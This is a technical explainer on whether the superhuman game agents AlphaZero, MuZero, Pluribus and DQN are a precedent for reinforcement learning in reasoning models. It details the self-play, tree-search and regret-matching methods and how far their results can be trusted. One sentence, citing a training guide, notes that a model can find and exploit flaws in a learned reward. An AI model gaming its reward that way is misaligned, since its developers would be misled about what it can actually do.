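# Superhuman game-playing systems as a precedent for reinforcement learning in reasoning models

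## The question and the ideas it rests on

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, the London laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented in December 2017. It beat the strongest chess programs of its day. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that in 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. But AlphaZero could play only the board game on which DeepMind had trained it.

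Between 2013 and 2020, reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, produced programs that beat the best humans at Go and poker and exceeded human scores on Atari video games. None of them could do anything outside its game. Since late 2024, AI companies have used the same kind of training on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming tasks that a program can mark. All major general-purpose models now receive some of it, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Some forecasters expect the same result as in games, with great skill where the scoring is exact and little elsewhere. Others think the result will differ because language models have already learned from a large part of what people have written.

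### The basic terms

A program learning noughts and crosses begins by putting its marks in random squares. When a game ends, it receives a number called the *reward*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the same scores that Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero. The training procedure then changes the program slightly, so that moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. *Reinforcement learning* repeats this process over thousands or millions of games.

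The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next move. For noughts and crosses, the policy could be a table that lists the probability of each move in every position, such as 60% for the centre and 40% for a corner on an empty board. Chess has too many positions for a table, about 10^47 according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). AlphaZero's policy was therefore a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a board position into a probability for each move. The program also looked ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one, which is called *tree search*.

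The noughts-and-crosses program needs an opponent. In *self-play*, that opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the same agent, so the program plays both sides and its opponent improves as fast as it does. This works because noughts and crosses is a *closed environment*, one with fixed rules that a computer can simulate fully with little computation. A laptop can play a million games without affecting the outside world. By contrast, each attempt at organising a conference takes months and costs money, caterers can cancel for reasons that no fixed rules cover, and nobody can run the event ten thousand times to compare venues.

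A *verifiable reward* is a score that a program can compute. For the question 17 × 24, a program can compare the model's final answer with 408 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the win or loss of a game as one such reward, along with symbolic checks of mathematics, tests of computer code and checks of formal proofs. No program can compute the quality of a letter of condolence, or of much else that people want from a language model. For such tasks, developers train a second model on human judgements to estimate the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the estimate is an approximation with flaws that the model being trained can find. Exact checks are also imperfect, since code can pass every test and still be wrong.

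A *base model* is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Its *prior* is what it already knows or tends to do at this point. Developers produce a *reasoning model* by then using reinforcement learning to make a language model write out its working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then explained unconvincingly that white sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

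In a reasoning model the policy is the language model itself, and each action is the next piece of text. One formula then covers both AlphaZero and the reasoning model, at least in outline. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[R(y)],$$

where y is a whole attempt (a finished game, or a written solution) and R(y) is its score. The formula leaves out the starting point. AlphaZero's network started from random numbers. A reasoning model starts from a base model, and most of the disagreement comes down to how much that matters.

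### A general method and a general agent

People use the name "AlphaZero" for both the training procedure and the network it produces. DeepMind ran the procedure on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board on the captor's side. The learning algorithm, the network design and almost all the settings stayed the same across the games, but the procedure produced three separate networks, each of which played one game.

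The procedure is a *general method*, meaning that it works on many tasks when run separately on each. A *general agent* would be a single trained system that performs many tasks, including some it never trained on. Such an agent would play chess, Go and shogi with one network, and would play passable draughts without having trained on it. AlphaZero is not such an agent. Plaat finds it remarkable that one architecture could learn three such different games, but notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

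DeepMind narrowed its claim even for the method. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in the preliminary paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported "superhuman performance in many challenging domains". The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* a year later, replaced "domains" with "games". The narrower word fits the evidence better because all three games have two players, fixed rules, a board that both sides see in full and an unambiguous result.

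The same distinction applies to reasoning models. If reinforcement learning is only a general method, it can improve a model on any task that someone has built a way to score, one task at a time. If it produces a general agent, training on mathematics will also make the model better at tasks like drafting contracts. Researchers call improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training *transfer*.

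AlphaZero needs careful handling as evidence about transfer, because the design of its networks left them almost no way to show any. The Go network takes in 17 grids of numbers that describe the board, the chess network 119 and the shogi network 362, by Plaat's count. The outputs differ as well, and a chess network cannot take a Go position as input. A language model receives every task, from algebra to contract law, as text and answers in text, so transfer is at least mechanically possible, though it may not happen.

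### The argument by precedent

The case for expecting reasoning models to repeat the history of game agents runs as follows.

1. Game-playing agents became superhuman where a program could score the outcome exactly and a computer could simulate the task cheaply.
2. The skill of those agents did not spread beyond the game.
3. Developers train reasoning models under similar conditions, by trial and error on tasks with verifiable rewards. *(This is the premise that the pretrained starting point puts in doubt.)*
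4. Therefore the gains of reasoning models will stay near the tasks that a program can score.

The argument is an analogy, and it works only if reasoning models share whatever made the game agents narrow. AlphaZero's narrowness has two obvious candidate causes. One is that training rewarded only winning at chess, so the network learned what wins at chess. The other is that the network started blank and saw only chess positions, so it had nothing else to apply its skill to. The precedent carries over to reasoning models if the narrow reward was the cause, because their rewards are narrow too, but not if the blank start was, because a base model has already learned about law, cookery and quantum mechanics before reinforcement learning begins. AlphaZero's results cannot show which was the cause, since both were present in every run.

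The training conditions differ in other ways too, and some of those differences support the pessimist's view. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the rules of Go as a perfect verifier and treats trustworthy reward, rather than text, as the scarce resource in other fields. A mathematics problem with a known answer comes close to that standard, and a programming task with a handful of tests is further from it. In medicine or strategy, people often cannot grade an answer that is better than their own. Self-play also gave AlphaZero an endless supply of opponents at the right level, whereas somebody has to write or generate a language model's problems and check the answers. If exact scoring and easily run simulations made the game agents superhuman, then reasoning models, which have less of both, might fall short even in the domains they are trained on.

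The word "near" in the conclusion needs a more precise meaning. Suppose a developer trains a model on competition algebra. The model might also improve at competition geometry, which is closely related, at physics problems, which a program could also score, or at negotiating a lease, which no program can score. Gains in geometry are consistent with the argument, and gains in physics probably are too. A large gain in negotiation would be strong evidence against it.

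### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution, and forecasts of its arrival depend on how much separate work is needed to get there from present systems. If skill spreads between domains, developers may only need to build ever harder tasks in a few domains that are easy to score, such as mathematics and programming, and competence in management or law will follow. If it does not, each kind of work needs its own tasks, scoring method and share of computing power, and the forecast depends on how fast developers can supply them. In a January 2026 essay, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes that many people in the industry hoped in early 2025 that skill would spread. As that hope faded, the community forecast for strong artificial general intelligence on the prediction site Metaculus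 moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over a year. 80,000 Hours also attributes the shift to other causes, including the cost of letting models think for longer, so it cannot all be put down to doubts about whether skill spreads. An update in February 2026 reported that experts were shortening their forecasts again.

AI could still advance quickly even if models excelled only at tasks that are easy to score. Programming is one of those tasks, and it is a large part of the work of building AI. Models that were superb at programming and mediocre at everything else could therefore speed up AI research and the development of the next generation of models. The size of the speedup would depend on how much of that research is programming, and 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies employ many people who do other things.

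### What each kind of evidence can establish

The record of the game systems consists of match results and published accounts of training. It is good evidence of what a given procedure achieved, because games have clear winners and DeepMind found that AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent run. But the game systems differ from reasoning models in starting point, design and tasks all at once, so the record is poor evidence of causes. Laboratories also tend to publish their successes, so the record contains little about closed environments in which reinforcement learning failed.

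Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Researchers take a base model, train one copy on mathematics, leave another alone and test both on something else. Any difference beyond chance comes from the training. Researchers can also test whether the training added an ability or only made an existing one more dependable. For this they often use *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. A model that gets a problem right once in fifty tries will usually fail at pass@1 and usually succeed at pass@200. The weakness of such experiments is their small scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes small models through the full sequence of training stages with chess in place of ordinary language. It acknowledges that its chess language has 81 symbols, that checking is exact, that reasoning does not mix with knowledge of the world, and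 that its largest model has a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It cautions against treating its figures as quantitative predictions for language models.

Researchers can use arguments to find gaps in the reasoning, as with the two candidate causes of AlphaZero's narrowness, and to identify which experiment would separate the candidates. They cannot use arguments to determine the size of an effect. If a pretrained model could carry skill from algebra to contract law, the gain might still be half a per cent or fifty per cent.

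Observations of deployed models have the scale that experiments lack, and they concern the systems people want to forecast, but outsiders rarely know what the training included. If a new model is better at booking flights, training on mathematics may have improved that skill, or the developer may have trained the model on booking flights. 80,000 Hours attributes the gains in autonomous work that Anthropic's models showed around the start of 2026 to direct training on such work. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that developers sometimes train models on the same questions later used to test them, and that results in controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

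A deployed model's weakness at a task does not by itself show that a missing reward is to blame. In one study cited in the safety report, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. A program could grade the answers to both sets equally well. The report traces gaps of this kind to training text that comes mostly from Western sources.

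## How AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero became superhuman

Between 2015 and 2020, DeepMind built game programs that needed less and less human input. AlphaGo began by imitating human experts at Go, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. AlphaZero used almost the same procedure for chess, shogi and Go. MuZero then matched AlphaZero without using the rules to look ahead, and DeepMind used the same method to learn 57 Atari video games.

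In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A chess program first beat the human world champion in 1997, by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring each with a formula that strong players helped write. That approach did not produce a champion Go program, because a Go position can have hundreds of legal moves and nobody could write a reliable formula for who was ahead.

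### AlphaGo and move 37

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used neural networks in place of the handwritten formula. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It trained a value network to predict the winner, using games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, tree search used the policy network to decide which moves to examine and the value network to judge the positions they led to. The search also ran rollouts, in which a faster and cruder policy played the game to the end.

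The first version, AlphaGo Fan, ran on 176 GPUs (graphics chips) and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. Commentators at first suspected an error, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo was first trained to imitate human moves, but its value network was trained on self-play games, and its search could choose a move that the policy network rated as unlikely. A single move is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could find, and training a program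 without human games was a better test.

### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran that test with AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaZero later used nearly the same four-step loop.

1. The network evaluates the position. A single network replaces AlphaGo's two. It takes a position s and produces a probability for every move, written **p**, and a value v, which predicts the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).
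2. Tree search improves on those probabilities. Each *simulation* follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for each move along the line. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and AlphaZero ran 800. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.
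3. The program plays the game out. It picks a move using **π**, searches again for the other side, and continues until the rules produce a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and v moves closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network.

The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so training always has a stronger player to copy. Once the network has learned to imitate the search's choices, the next search starts from better guesses and produces better choices again. In the simple scheme for noughts and crosses, every move in a won game became more likely. AlphaZero instead uses search to give each move its own training target, even when the side making it went on to lose, and most training of language models has no such target.

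#### Choosing what to search

A search that tried all moves equally would waste most of its simulations, and one that only followed the network's favourite would never discover that the network was wrong. At each position along a line, the search picks the move a with the highest score under the formula

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right].$$

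- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached after playing a in position s. Here it runs from 0 (loss) to 1 (win).
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to a before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have already tried a, its *visit count*. The sum under the square root adds up the visit counts of all the moves b available in s.
- c_puct sets how much the search explores. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, give a value that starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, to about 1.29 after 800. They kept AlphaZero's settings for board games.

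The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that look promising to the network but have had few visits. Suppose a position has three candidate moves and the search has run 100 simulations, so the square root is 10. With c_puct at 1.25, the scores might be as follows.

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 69 | 0.52 | 0.107 | 0.627 |
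| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.150 | 0.630 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.156 | **0.656** |

Move A has the highest probability and the best average, but the next simulation goes to C because C has had only seven visits. If that simulation reaches a position worth 0.90, C's average rises to 0.55. The extra visit shrinks C's bonus to 0.140, but its score is now 0.690, so the search picks C again. If the position is worth only 0.10 instead, C's score falls to 0.590 and the search picks B.

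Suppose C's average settles at 0.60 while the averages of A and B don't change. After 800 simulations, A will have roughly 240 visits, B 80 and C 480. The network's probabilities for the three moves were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search changed them to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. In a match, the program would play C because it has the most visits.

The formula can also cause the search to miss a good move if the network gives it a very low probability. At a probability of 0.0001, for example, the move's bonus is below 0.004 even after 800 simulations, so the search will almost never try it. DeepMind dealt with this during training by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of 25% in AlphaGo Zero. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero also chose moves in proportion to their visits instead of always playing the most visited one, so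 that the games covered a wider range of positions.

#### Learning from the search and the result

Training reduces a single number, the *loss*, which measures how far the network's predictions were from their targets:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the value prediction. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. If the player lost instead, it is (−1 − 0.1)², or 1.21.

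The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. The notation means multiplying each move's search probability by the logarithm of its network probability and adding up the products. In the three-move example, this term is about 1.66. It would drop to 0.90, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

In the third term, θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term penalises large values of θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise the quirks of particular games.

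The result z is a crude signal, because when a player loses through one blunder on move 150, every good move before it gets the same −1 as the blunder. Over millions of games these errors largely average out, and positions that tend to lead to wins receive higher values. Those values guide the search, which produces the move targets for training.

### Why self-play keeps producing a useful signal

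A beginner that plays only against a world champion loses every game, so its value network soon predicts −1 (a loss) for every position and is always right. The results then no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones, and the same problem arises when the opponent always loses.

If a player wins with probability w and there are no draws, the variance of the ±1 result is 4w(1 − w). It is zero when the outcome is certain, about 0.04 when the player wins 1% of the time, and 1, its maximum, when the players are equal. A program that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent, so it wins about half of its games whether it plays like a beginner or a grandmaster. Researchers call this an *automatic curriculum* because the tasks get harder as the learner improves, without anyone arranging them.

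AlphaGo Zero's training games show how the curriculum progressed. After three hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it was using territory, influence and the basics of keeping groups of stones alive, and by 70 hours its games involved several battles at once. However, Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn early, only much later in training.

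Self-play does not guarantee steady progress. A program could learn strategy A, then B, which beats A, then C, which beats B, and then return to A, which beats C. To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to produce training games only after that network had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network, and it still reached superhuman strength.

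Draws also weaken the signal. Most of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish were draws, and two equally strong chess programs can also draw most of their games. More seriously, self-play trains a program only on positions that its own games reach. Researchers later showed that weak opponents could beat strong Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

### Training and results

The table gives the scale and main result of each program. The number of games used to train AlphaZero's Go network comes from *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, in which Yamashita (2019) compared the supplementary tables of the two versions of the AlphaZero paper and found that the count had risen from 21 million to 140 million.

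| Program | Training | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play, over several months | 48 TPUs in matches | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million games in 3 days | 64 GPUs to train the network; 4 TPUs in matches | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million games in 40 days | As above, with a larger network | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
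| AlphaZero, chess | 700,000 training steps in 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 16 to train the network; 4 in matches | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 700,000 steps in 12 hours | As for chess | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million games in 13 days | As for chess | Won 61% of games against the short-run AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero, each board game | 1 million steps | 1,000 TPUs for self-play, 16 to train the network | Matched AlphaZero, and slightly exceeded it in Go |
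| MuZero, each Atari game | 20 billion frames in 12 hours | 32 TPUs for play, 8 to train the network | Median score 2,041% of a human tester's |

#### What the human games contributed

The 100–0 result suggests that training on human games had limited AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that a more modern network design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around another 600. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75% of games.

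DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves in a collection of human games, and it eventually predicted 60.4% of them correctly. The self-play network was weaker at first but overtook this network within 24 hours, even though it was worse at predicting human moves. This shows that reinforcement learning could go further than imitation, but not whether imitation is a bad starting point for reinforcement learning.

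AlphaGo Master gives better evidence on the effect of the starting point. It used AlphaGo Zero's network design, search and reinforcement learning, but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Master also used rollouts and human-designed inputs, so the loss can't be attributed to its starting point alone. Still, reinforcement learning reached superhuman play at Go from either start. Starting from human data did not let Master play anything besides Go, but that data contained only Go games.

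#### How much the search contributed

A large part of AlphaGo Zero's strength in matches came from computation during the game. Its network was not superhuman on its own. When DeepMind made it play its most probable move without looking ahead, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185.

AlphaZero's search was also selective. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to the more promising moves. When Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, AlphaZero still won the match. Against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, it won 46% of games with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

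#### How far to trust AlphaZero's results

In a preliminary 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its first chess match against Stockfish, with both programs limited to one minute per move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, critics objected to the playing conditions and pointed to a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. For the final paper, DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in its championship. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings, and AlphaZero won both matches by a large margin.

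AlphaZero's Go result is more modest than it looks, because it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, not the stronger one that had trained for 40, and it used almost 30 times as many training games. But AlphaGo Zero had an advantage in training. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, and AlphaZero didn't use the technique in chess, shogi or Go. Its 61% score against AlphaGo Zero shows that the more general procedure could make up for this, given enough training games.

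AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs playing games in parallel. On one TPU, the full nine hours of chess self-play would take about five years, and the 13 days of Go self-play about 178 years.

The AlphaZero paper bases its claim of superhuman play on wins against programs that were already stronger than people. It reports no matches against humans, but *ELF OpenGo* (2019) does so for Go. It describes an independent team's open-source version of AlphaZero, which won all 20 of its games against top professionals. That result also makes it unlikely that AlphaZero's strength depended on an unpublished DeepMind technique.

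### MuZero and planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator. To search through a knight move and the reply to it, the program must compute where the pieces would stand, which replies are legal and whether the game has ended. A programmer can write down these rules for chess, but many practical problems, such as controlling a robot, have no exact simulator.

MuZero learns a three-part model that its search uses in place of the game's rules. The first part turns the current observation, such as a Go board or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a *hidden state*, a large set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search can then look several moves ahead by applying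 the second part repeatedly.

Training runs the model forward for five steps from a position in a real game, using the actions that the program actually took. It then adjusts all three parts together to bring the predicted move probabilities closer to the search's, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted rewards closer to the points scored. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for choosing moves, because no part of the loss requires it to resemble the board.

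Only MuZero's search worked without the rules of the game, although the whole system is often described as learning "without the rules". The training games still followed the real rules, which determined the winner and the legal moves in the current position. During the search, MuZero could consider illegal moves or play on past the end of a game. The network soon learned to give illegal moves very low probabilities, because they never occurred in the games it trained on.

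In Go, MuZero's learned model fully replaced the simulator. DeepMind trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but it matched the performance of AlphaZero, which used an exact simulator, even when both had up to 10 seconds.

#### The Atari results

Atari games, unlike board games, have a single player, a screen of pixels and points awarded during play. MuZero's median score across 57 games was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which did not plan ahead. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. Its mean score was much higher than its median, at 4,999%, because a few games allow enormous scores. A median does not reflect how low the worst scores are, so these figures do not show that MuZero beat humans in every game.

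MuZero needed far more practice than a person would. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, needed less new experience because it used its latest network to run new searches on games it had already played. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, while the best earlier method with that amount of data reached 431%.

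Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. Training was also less dependable in some games, where runs of the same procedure could end with very different scores. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* gives results for ten separate runs on five games. The average score in Q*bert was 237,394 with a standard deviation of 193,266, compared with an average of 210,060 and a standard deviation of 15,521 in Ms. Pac-Man.

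### What DeepMind still had to supply

Each program removed some human input, but people continued to provide several things for every new game.

- Rules and scoring. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the rules throughout their search, and MuZero needed them to run and score its training games. Even the scoring took some thought. Go players normally agree when a game is over, which a program playing at random cannot do, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring system that works for any final position.
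- The legal moves. AlphaZero received them for every position in the search, and MuZero only for the position on the board.
- An encoding of the board and the moves. For chess, MuZero's designers fed in the last 100 positions instead of the last eight, so that the network could predict draws correctly. Some chess draws depend on what has happened over many moves, and the designers had to know this. They encoded each chess move with eight grids of numbers and each shogi move with 11.
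- A few settings. DeepMind scaled AlphaZero's exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and changed the schedule for the size of the training adjustments. The noise setting can matter a good deal. In experiments with the game Connect 4, *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* found that a good choice improved AlphaZero's play considerably. DeepMind also chose when to stop overlong games. The settings that one of AlphaZero's developers posted in the forum thread *Alphazero news* include a limit of 512 moves for chess and shogi and 722 for Go.
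- A new network for each game. As with AlphaZero, DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for every board game, and also for every Atari game.

DeepMind had less reason to keep the networks separate in Atari than in board games. All 57 Atari games use the same screen format and the same set of 18 actions, so one network could have played them all. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledged that several games could in principle share a model, and that researchers could test a trained model on games it had never seen, but left both to future work.

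## How agents learned poker, Atari, Dota 2 and StarCraft

Go, chess and shogi suited AlphaZero because both players see the whole board, a program can compute the result of any move, and self-play provides an equal opponent. Many other games lack at least one of these conditions. Poker players hide their cards, and most Atari games have no second player. Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide much of the map and require thousands of decisions in real time. Researchers built strong agents for all of these games, but each agent relied on something that AlphaZero didn't need.

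### Poker

AlphaZero's search gives each position a single value. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, use rock-paper-scissors to explain why this fails when players hide information. Suppose one player secretly chooses first, and her search assumes that her opponent will play each option a third of the time. Then rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero, so the search may settle on rock every time. An opponent who notices this will always play paper and win. The program therefore has to find good probabilities for its moves instead of a single best move.

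The usual target is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage.

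#### Regret matching

Poker programs approach an equilibrium through *regret matching*. A player's regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player actually earned. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, with a win worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

| Action | Result against paper | Regret | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (played) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
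| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The last column divides each regret by their sum, which is 3. Regrets accumulate over many rounds, so after T rounds the probability of action a is

$$\sigma_{T+1}(a) = \frac{R_T^+(a)}{\sum_b R_T^+(b)},$$

where R_T^+(a) is the total regret for a, with negative totals counted as zero. If the player next chooses scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. When two copies of the program play each other, these probabilities keep moving, but their average over all rounds approaches one third each.

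*Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, applies the same idea to every decision in a poker game. The program plays a hand against copies of itself, then reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less the other actions would have earned against the current strategies. It adds these differences to the regrets for those decisions and plays another hand. In two-player poker, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

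CFR can store its regrets in a table, so it does not need a neural network. It needs an exact simulator because the program has to replay hands with different actions. Brown and Sandholm point out that this review of untaken actions distinguishes CFR from the self-play methods used in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The difference also makes poker a less close precedent for reasoning models, which learn by adjusting a network after their attempts are scored.

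#### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to list in a table with an action for each. Earlier programs merged similar hands and bet sizes to reduce the number to about 10^14, and they played worse than experts. In 2015, one such program, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand. One mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, a compulsory bet that opens each hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb per hand.

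Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe DeepStack, a poker program that recalculates its strategy at every decision. It searches only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate how much each possible hand would be worth beyond that point. The researchers trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations with computed solutions, and used no human games.

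DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands the researchers had requested, and DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb per hand. Only the top three players won prizes, so those who fell behind had little financial reason to concentrate.

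Libratus used no neural network. It computed a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game in advance, then calculated a more detailed one near the end of each hand. In January 2017, it played four specialists in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Science* in 2018 that it won by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. The margin is smaller than DeepStack's, but the longer match against specialists is better evidence of superhuman play.

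Pluribus, which also had no neural network, played the six-player game. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, and CFR may not find one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat strong humans. They computed the basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, for an estimated $144. During play, Pluribus searched for improvements to it, assuming that any player might later switch between the basic strategy and three versions of it, one that leaned towards folding, one towards calling and one towards raising. It worked out what to do with every hand it could be holding before acting on its actual cards, so that its bets would not reveal them.

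In one test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, but the 48 mbb margin is slightly less than two standard errors above zero.

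The poker programs could play only poker, though their methods could apply to other games with hidden information. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* calls Pluribus "poker-specific". Its designers gave it between one and 14 bet sizes to consider at each decision and grouped similar hands together.

### Atari

Atari agents learned from the game's score, not through self-play. Some games, such as Boxing, include an opponent, but the game controls it, so it does not improve with the agent. In many games the score changes every few seconds, which makes it easier to tell which actions helped than if the agent learned only from a win or loss.

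The program DQN, short for deep Q-network, used a method called *Q-learning*. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Q(s,a) is an estimate of the points that the agent will collect after taking action a in situation s, with later points counting slightly less. AlphaZero calculates a similar quantity by looking ahead, whereas DQN learns it from experience and does not search. After each action, Q-learning makes the update

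$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action there. The number γ discounts later points, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the agent values firing at 2 points. It fires, scores 1 point and reaches a situation whose best action it values at 3. With γ at 0.99, this experience suggests that firing is worth 1 + 0.99 × 3, or 3.97 points. With α at 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.197. Over many updates, it also raises its estimates for the earlier actions that made scoring possible.

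DQN replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that took screen images as input. It also stored past experiences and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to make good training data. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 games but trained a separate network for each, so no single agent learned to play them all.

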